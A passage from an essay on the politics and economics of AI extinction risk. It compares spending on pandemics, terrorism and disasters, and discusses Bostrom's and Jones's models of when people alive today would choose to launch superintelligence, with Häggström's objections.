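Governments can reduce this doubt. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, asked people about raising petrol taxes to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when the repairs would be managed by local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers rather than Congress. In other experiments, people were more willing to pay if the taxes went into a dedicated fund. Giving unelected, non-partisan officials control of the budget did little to reassure them. So an AI safety tax might be more popular if the money went into its own fund, but putting independent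 experts in charge might not help.

### Ten years is several elections

A catastrophe in October 2036 would fall within the lifetime of almost every American voter under 60. Before then, the United States will hold presidential elections in 2028 and 2032 and four elections for the House of Representatives, the last in 2034. The current president can't run again. A president who wins in both 2028 and 2032 would still be in office in late 2036, but would have last faced voters four years earlier.

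Members of Congress can stay longer, but they can't count on it. A member with an 80 per cent chance of keeping the seat at each election has about a 41 per cent chance of keeping it through all four elections before October 2036. A member who cares only about holding office would therefore give a benefit that arrives then about two-fifths of the weight of one today, even if voters were certain to notice it and be grateful.

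Politicians would also die in an extinction, but their own safety is a weak motive for reducing the risk. Lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 to a president who values their own life at $10 million. That is probably too little to outweigh a serious risk of losing an election.

There is less direct evidence about how far ahead politicians look than about how far ahead voters do. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas found in 2023 that politicians put the short term first if they believe citizens want them to. That belief could be wrong, since the citizens in these experiments were not especially impatient. If so, showing politicians better evidence about voters might change how they act.

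Elections can't be the whole explanation, though. If the long wait were the main obstacle, voters should have rewarded disaster projects that presidents finished within one term, and they didn't. Democracies also vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in long-term social goods (Jacobs, 2016, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*), although all of them hold regular elections.

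### Pandemic preparedness after Covid-19

Covid-19 killed millions of people and, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025), cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output up to 2024. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the panel in 2021 to work out how to pay for protection against the next pandemic. When the panel met again in 2025, it found that governments had provided far less than it had asked for.

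| Money for | What the panel wants | What governments and others have provided |
|---|---|---|
| The Pandemic Fund | $10 billion a year | Nearly $3 billion in total by mid-2026 |
| All international preparedness | At least $15 billion a year | Far less than that |
| Preparedness of all kinds, worldwide | 0.1–0.2% of GDP, or $110–220 billion a year | Just over $100 billion a year before Covid-19; $267 billion in 2021; $230 billion in 2022 |
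| Protection against biological threats, from defence budgets | 0.5–1% of those budgets, or $12–25 billion a year | Little so far |

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It opened in November 2022, and by mid-2026 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). That is about 8 per cent of what the panel's $10 billion a year would have provided by then. Devex's *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan* reported that the fund had raised $2 billion in its first year and then asked for another $2 billion over two years. It therefore seems to have received about half of its second request.

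Over the Pandemic Fund's first three rounds, countries asked for more than six times the money it had available, according to a progress report (Pandemic Fund, 2026). In February 2026, the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

The panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. Spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by just over 2 per cent. The panel's larger target, 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, is small compared with the nearly 4 per cent of GDP that Americans lost as they tried to avoid Covid-19.

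World spending on pandemic preparedness more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, so COVID-19 had a real effect. The latest worldwide figures are for 2022, when emergency money was still arriving, and most signs since then point to decline. The G20 High Level Independent Panel says political will is waning as rich countries cut foreign aid, which paid for 78 per cent of preparedness in the poorest countries in 2022. In August 2026, Health Policy Watch reported that Germany's draft budget for 2027 would cut its flexible funding for pandemic preparedness by 15.3 per cent, although some policymakers were resisting.

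Free-riding and a lack of concern for foreigners could explain much of the Pandemic Fund's shortfall, because much of its money protects people in poorer countries first and donors can hope that other donors will pay. In 2022, rich countries spent about $122 per person on preparedness, while the poorest spent $3.50. American spending on floods and earthquakes is better evidence of how people treat danger to themselves, because it protects the country's own voters and the federal government can tax all of them to pay for it.

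Even so, governments take pandemics much more seriously than AI. Before Covid-19, the world spent roughly $100 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, about fifty times the traceable spending on AI safety in 2026. The $100 billion probably includes a good deal of ordinary public health work, so the ratio somewhat overstates the difference.

### Why airport security gets the money

Healy and Malhotra cite attacks on passenger jets as a danger that American governments do not neglect. After terrorists flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, the government invested heavily in preventing further attacks, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may even have given such attacks too much attention.

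Their spending data show the same change in priorities. Between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per American. When grants to fire departments are included, most of them related to terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55. The government was spending more on terrorism and less on natural disasters, though both threatened people already alive, so whether the victims live now or in the future can't explain the difference.

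Visibility is one likely reason, since airline passengers see the scanners every time they fly but few people could say how strong their local levee is. The attacks had also shown everyone what a failure looked like. Voters don't expect a president to stop an earthquake, but terrorism has culprits, so voters would probably blame a president who let them strike again.

Governments also spend heavily to prevent wars that may never happen. Going by the panel's figures, the countries it wants contributions from have combined defence and security budgets of about $2.5 trillion a year, about ten times what the world spent on pandemic preparedness in 2022. Defence has visible enemies and contractors who lobby for it, but the spending shows that governments can pay for prevention year after year, including against disasters that most living voters have never experienced.

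### How AI differs from floods and pandemics

Hurricane Katrina, the 2001 attacks and Covid-19 each led to new funding for prevention. AI has not caused a disaster on that scale. Smaller incidents may have some effect. Britain, for example, gave its AI Security Institute more money after security incidents during model testing. But if the first major AI disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. A lesser disaster might frighten people into acting, although Bechtel and Mannino's results suggest they would also need evidence that prevention works.

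A president can neglect a levee and still win votes by sending cheques to flooded families, but no one would be left to receive relief after human extinction. That should make prevention slightly more attractive to politicians who take the danger seriously, though voters couldn't punish the others after an extinction.

Governments may find it harder to prevent an AI disaster than a flood, even if voters feel equally strongly about both, because the danger from AI comes from a growing industry. Building a levee brings work to local contractors, but limiting what AI companies can release costs those companies money, and there are few enough of them to organise against such limits.

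AI differs from earthquakes, however, because governments can regulate the companies that build it. Voters can also blame those companies for a disaster, so they may react to it more as they would to terrorism than to bad weather. They would probably have little sympathy for a president who had ignored warnings about an AI system that then killed thousands of people. Fear of that blame could persuade politicians to act before an accident, but mainly those who expect to be in office when it happens.

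## How the benefits of AI to people alive today change their interest in safety

The people whom AI might kill could also benefit from it, and a short timeline brings both the danger and the benefits sooner. Most people alive today would live to benefit if AI cured ageing in 2040, but hardly any would if it did so in 2120. A selfish person may therefore accept a risk that their great-grandchildren would strongly prefer them to refuse.

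### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who already exist. His earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He thinks building superintelligence is better compared to risky surgery for a fatal illness than to Russian roulette, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will probably die within decades.

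Suppose people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds, and launching it kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be two thirds.

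The 97 per cent limit assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's 40 years are worth about 18 and his 1,400 years about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent. At 33 per cent, the average rate among adults in experiments, it would be about 7 per cent. Many people may therefore have a much weaker selfish reason to gamble than the 97 per cent implies.

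### The best time to launch

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

Here *m₀* is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence, *m₁* is that risk afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. For someone with 40 years left to live, *m₀* is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.

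If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk has reached 32 per cent. Another year of safety work would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with a 68 per cent chance of success. This would reduce their chance of benefiting by about 1.7 points, so waiting longer is not worthwhile.

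Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner. If the 50 per cent risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, because too many of them would die before waiting reduced the risk much. If it halved every year, they should wait just under four years.

The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to two starting points. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

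| Assumption | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year: best delay | Risk at launch | Risk of 50%, falling 5% a year: best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 0.7 years | 19% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 15% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | None | 20% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 18% | 9 years | 31% |

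Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that success would bring, while the loss from dying soon after launch stays nearly as large. But if life after AI would be much better, impatient people also want it to start sooner. The last row reflects that few people would accept an even chance of death for an even chance of doubling the years they have left. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics research, where it is fairly mild.

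All these delays are probably too short, even for people who care only about themselves. In the model, everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying every year. But the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites are only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. People with 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that time, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than in the model. With realistic survival rates, under which about 85 per cent of people alive today would still be living in 2045, the 0.7-year delay in the first row rises to about 10 years and the risk at launch falls to about 7 per cent. The 8.8-year delay rises to about 20 years and the risk falls to about 18 per cent.

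Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before anyone can build superintelligence from any pause after that. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it can even be worth getting sooner to the point where superintelligence can be built, and the best pause there is often a few months or years.

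Another of his models adds safety tests. A system with a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails half its tests, and one with a 5 per cent chance fails one in 20. Basing the launch on the results is better than fixing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge would hold back a system that kept failing.

### Why the old and the young want different dates

Under Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, someone with eight years left to live does best if AI is launched at once, while someone with 60 years left does best if the launch is delayed by 14.7 years. The gap is wider with real death rates. An 80-year-old American would still do best with a more or less immediate launch, but a 20-year-old, who is very unlikely to die before middle age, would do best with a delay of more than 30 years.

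People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, this is a reason for society to launch sooner. Bostrom considers the opposing view that 70 years or so make a full life, so the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. He replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

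These differences complicate the prediction that a shorter timeline should worry people over 50 the most. A shorter timeline greatly increases both a 50-year-old's chance of being killed by AI and their chance of being cured by it.

Surveys give only mixed support to the idea that older people are more willing to gamble on AI. YouGov found that 62 per cent of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But younger people were also more likely to expect it within ten years (30 per cent against 13 per cent). And in the Annenberg survey, people over 65 were the age group most likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. They may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may not expect AI to lengthen their own lives.

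Delay could also last longer than any one generation wants. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this unless one country or international body controls the decision.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

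In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption*

The left side is 10. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. That is less than 10, so Americans should start using AI. As they get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

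How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money brings less satisfaction as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same satisfaction (log utility), they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones called this result surprising when he discussed the model with SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. If satisfaction instead has a limit that even infinite wealth can't exceed, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the left side is then only 5.

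Poorer people should accept more risk, because extra money would benefit them more. In the version of the model where satisfaction levels off as consumption rises, an average American should accept a risk of up to about 1.7 per cent a year in exchange for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 per cent.

Jones's second model includes medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, it grows by 10 per cent a year, but everyone faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

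| How quickly extra wealth loses its value | AI only speeds up growth | AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

More money does little for people who are already rich, but another year of life is still worth having. Longer lives also offset the danger directly, because the danger itself reduces life expectancy. In the middle row, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, far less than doubling life expectancy does. So the case for taking large risks with AI rests mainly on medicine, unless extra wealth keeps its value unusually well.

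Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, made the first model more realistic by letting the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. In the case where this mattered most, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that would cut a 1 per cent yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3 per cent. In several others it was slightly harmful, because it delayed the growth from AI.

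### What later generations would choose

People alive today care a great deal whether superintelligence arrives in 2035 or 2095, because most of them will be dead by 2095. Someone born in 2100 would hardly care which date it was, as long as humanity survived.

The same 50 per cent risk, falling by 5 per cent a year, can show the size of this difference. If future generations counted in full, almost all that would matter is whether humanity survives. Suppose that is all that matters. The only reason not to wait is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. From Ord's estimates, that chance is roughly 7 per cent over the century, or about 0.08 per cent a year. At that rate, it is worth waiting nearly 70 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1.5 per cent. Given real death rates, people alive today would do best to launch after about 20 years, when the risk is still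 18 per cent.

The interests of living and future generations therefore still conflict, even though the living are in danger themselves. In Gardiner's account of climate change, the living enjoy cheap energy and leave most of the damage to others. With AI they would share the danger, but they would count only their own deaths as a loss, not the absence of every generation that might have followed. Short timelines give them a reason to lower the risk from 50 per cent, but no selfish reason to keep waiting until it is 1.5 per cent.

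Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best on an impersonal view, provided they made extinction less likely. The seventy-year delay is only an illustration, since safety work might stop making progress long before then, and a world that could enforce such a delay might be dangerous in other ways.

Jones found that giving future people more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In the middle row of his table, with infinite wealth, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But his planner has to use AI now or never. If people could wait and have the same technology later at a lower risk, later generations would still get their longer lives,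 and the reason to accept a 91 per cent risk would disappear. So the generations conflict more over when to launch superintelligence than over whether to launch it.

### Objections to the gamble

The case for an early launch depends on superintelligence delivering medicine that nobody has yet invented. Suppose it has only a 10 per cent chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, so launching raises life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 77 per cent. If people discount future years of life at 3 per cent a year, that limit falls to about 7 per cent. Even with such doubts about medicine, the case holds easily if people give full weight to the distant future of their own lives, but only barely if they discount it.

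Doctors might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. He models large falls in mortality but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and his main results assume no such falls. Anyone who thinks such treatments are likely in the next few decades should prefer a longer wait than those results suggest.

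His models also assume that everyone shares the benefits. If only rich people could afford treatment, everyone else would face the same danger for a much smaller reward. The models leave out futures in which people survive but live under a brutal dictatorship or in some other condition worse than death. But an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and in that case people could accept a higher chance of building one.

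Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom accepts that an old woman might want to wait for her grandchild's sake, but replies that young people may want AI sooner for their parents' sake, and that the two might roughly cancel out. That seems fair for affection within families, but not for concern about humanity's survival, which always favours caution. Suppose AI would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, and they value humanity's survival as much as another 40 years of their own life. They should then accept a risk of at most 20 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they cared only about their own lifespan.

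The models also treat a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that his own models do the same, and that many people intuitively disagree. Hardly anyone would support killing one person in five so that the rest could live longer. Accepting a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies exposes each person to the same risk of death, and it could also end humanity.

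The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch of superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to it. He doesn't require unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. A defender of an early launch could answer that the people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. But that is a reason to ask everyone, including the old and the sick, rather than let one company decide. A vote might well lead to a long wait. At real death rates, a selfish 40-year-old facing the same risk, which starts at 50 per cent and falls over time, would want to wait about 20 years.

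Häggström also thinks that Bostrom's focus on well-being misses what people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1 per cent. One reader replied that they would accept 1 per cent and seriously consider 20 per cent. Häggström admitted that his evidence about ordinary people was anecdotal, but insisted that someone should at least ask them first.

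No pollster seems to have published a survey that asks this. The closest is an online survey, reported by nablatheta in *My hobby*, that asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Sixty-six per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. Long life is evidently more popular than Häggström's imagined conversation suggests, but the question involved no risk. A useful survey would offer a specific number of extra years, vary the chance that everyone dies, and include the option of waiting to get the same years at lower risk.

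Bostrom says his paper covers only existing people's interests, leaves the impersonal view for later work, and "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that readers may act on. He particularly worries that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might read the paper as support for going faster.

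The criticism seems partly right. The paper states the restriction in its title, introduction and conclusion, but readers can easily repeat its "swift to harbor" motto without mentioning it. Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies without endorsing it, and this view is the right one for predicting what selfish voters would want. But it is a poor guide for a government whose citizens also care about their descendants.

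### Wanting AI soon and paying for safety

A person who wants superintelligence as soon as possible still has good reason to want its launch to succeed. If success means 1,400 more years of life, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth 14 years on average. If it means an ordinary lifespan of 40 years, the same reduction is worth less than five months. With a 3 per cent discount rate the difference is smaller, but the reduction is still worth nearly twice as much to the person who expects 1,400 years. Jones's later estimates of how much to spend on safety include only the value of ordinary lifespans, so they may be too low for people who expect AI to cure ageing.

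Bostrom's basic model estimates how much people alive today could gain from faster safety work. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, launching at once gives people 700 more years on average. If that risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 8.8 years, which raises the average to 774. If more money could double the pace of safety work, the average would rise to about 910 years, and the best launch date would move by only seven months. With a 3 per cent discount rate, doubling the pace would bring the best launch date forward by about four years. Nobody knows whether money could double the pace, but impatient people have as much reason as anyone to find out.

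The potential benefits of AI give people alive today more reason to oppose rules that slow it down. If superintelligence would immediately prevent most deaths, a month's delay would lead to about five million deaths, or 0.06 per cent of the world's population. On that assumption, a month of extra testing is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.06 percentage points. That seems a low threshold for testing a system that might kill everyone, but a pause in which researchers learned nothing would not meet it. Bostrom adds that a pause could move development to less careful countries, or leave companies with so much unused computing power that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

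The prospect of a longer life could therefore explain why some people resist a pause, but not why they would object to a bigger budget for safety research. It probably explains little about most voters. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, so they have little reason to hurry. Investors and AI company staff are more likely to expect large gains, and they have more influence over how fast AI advances.
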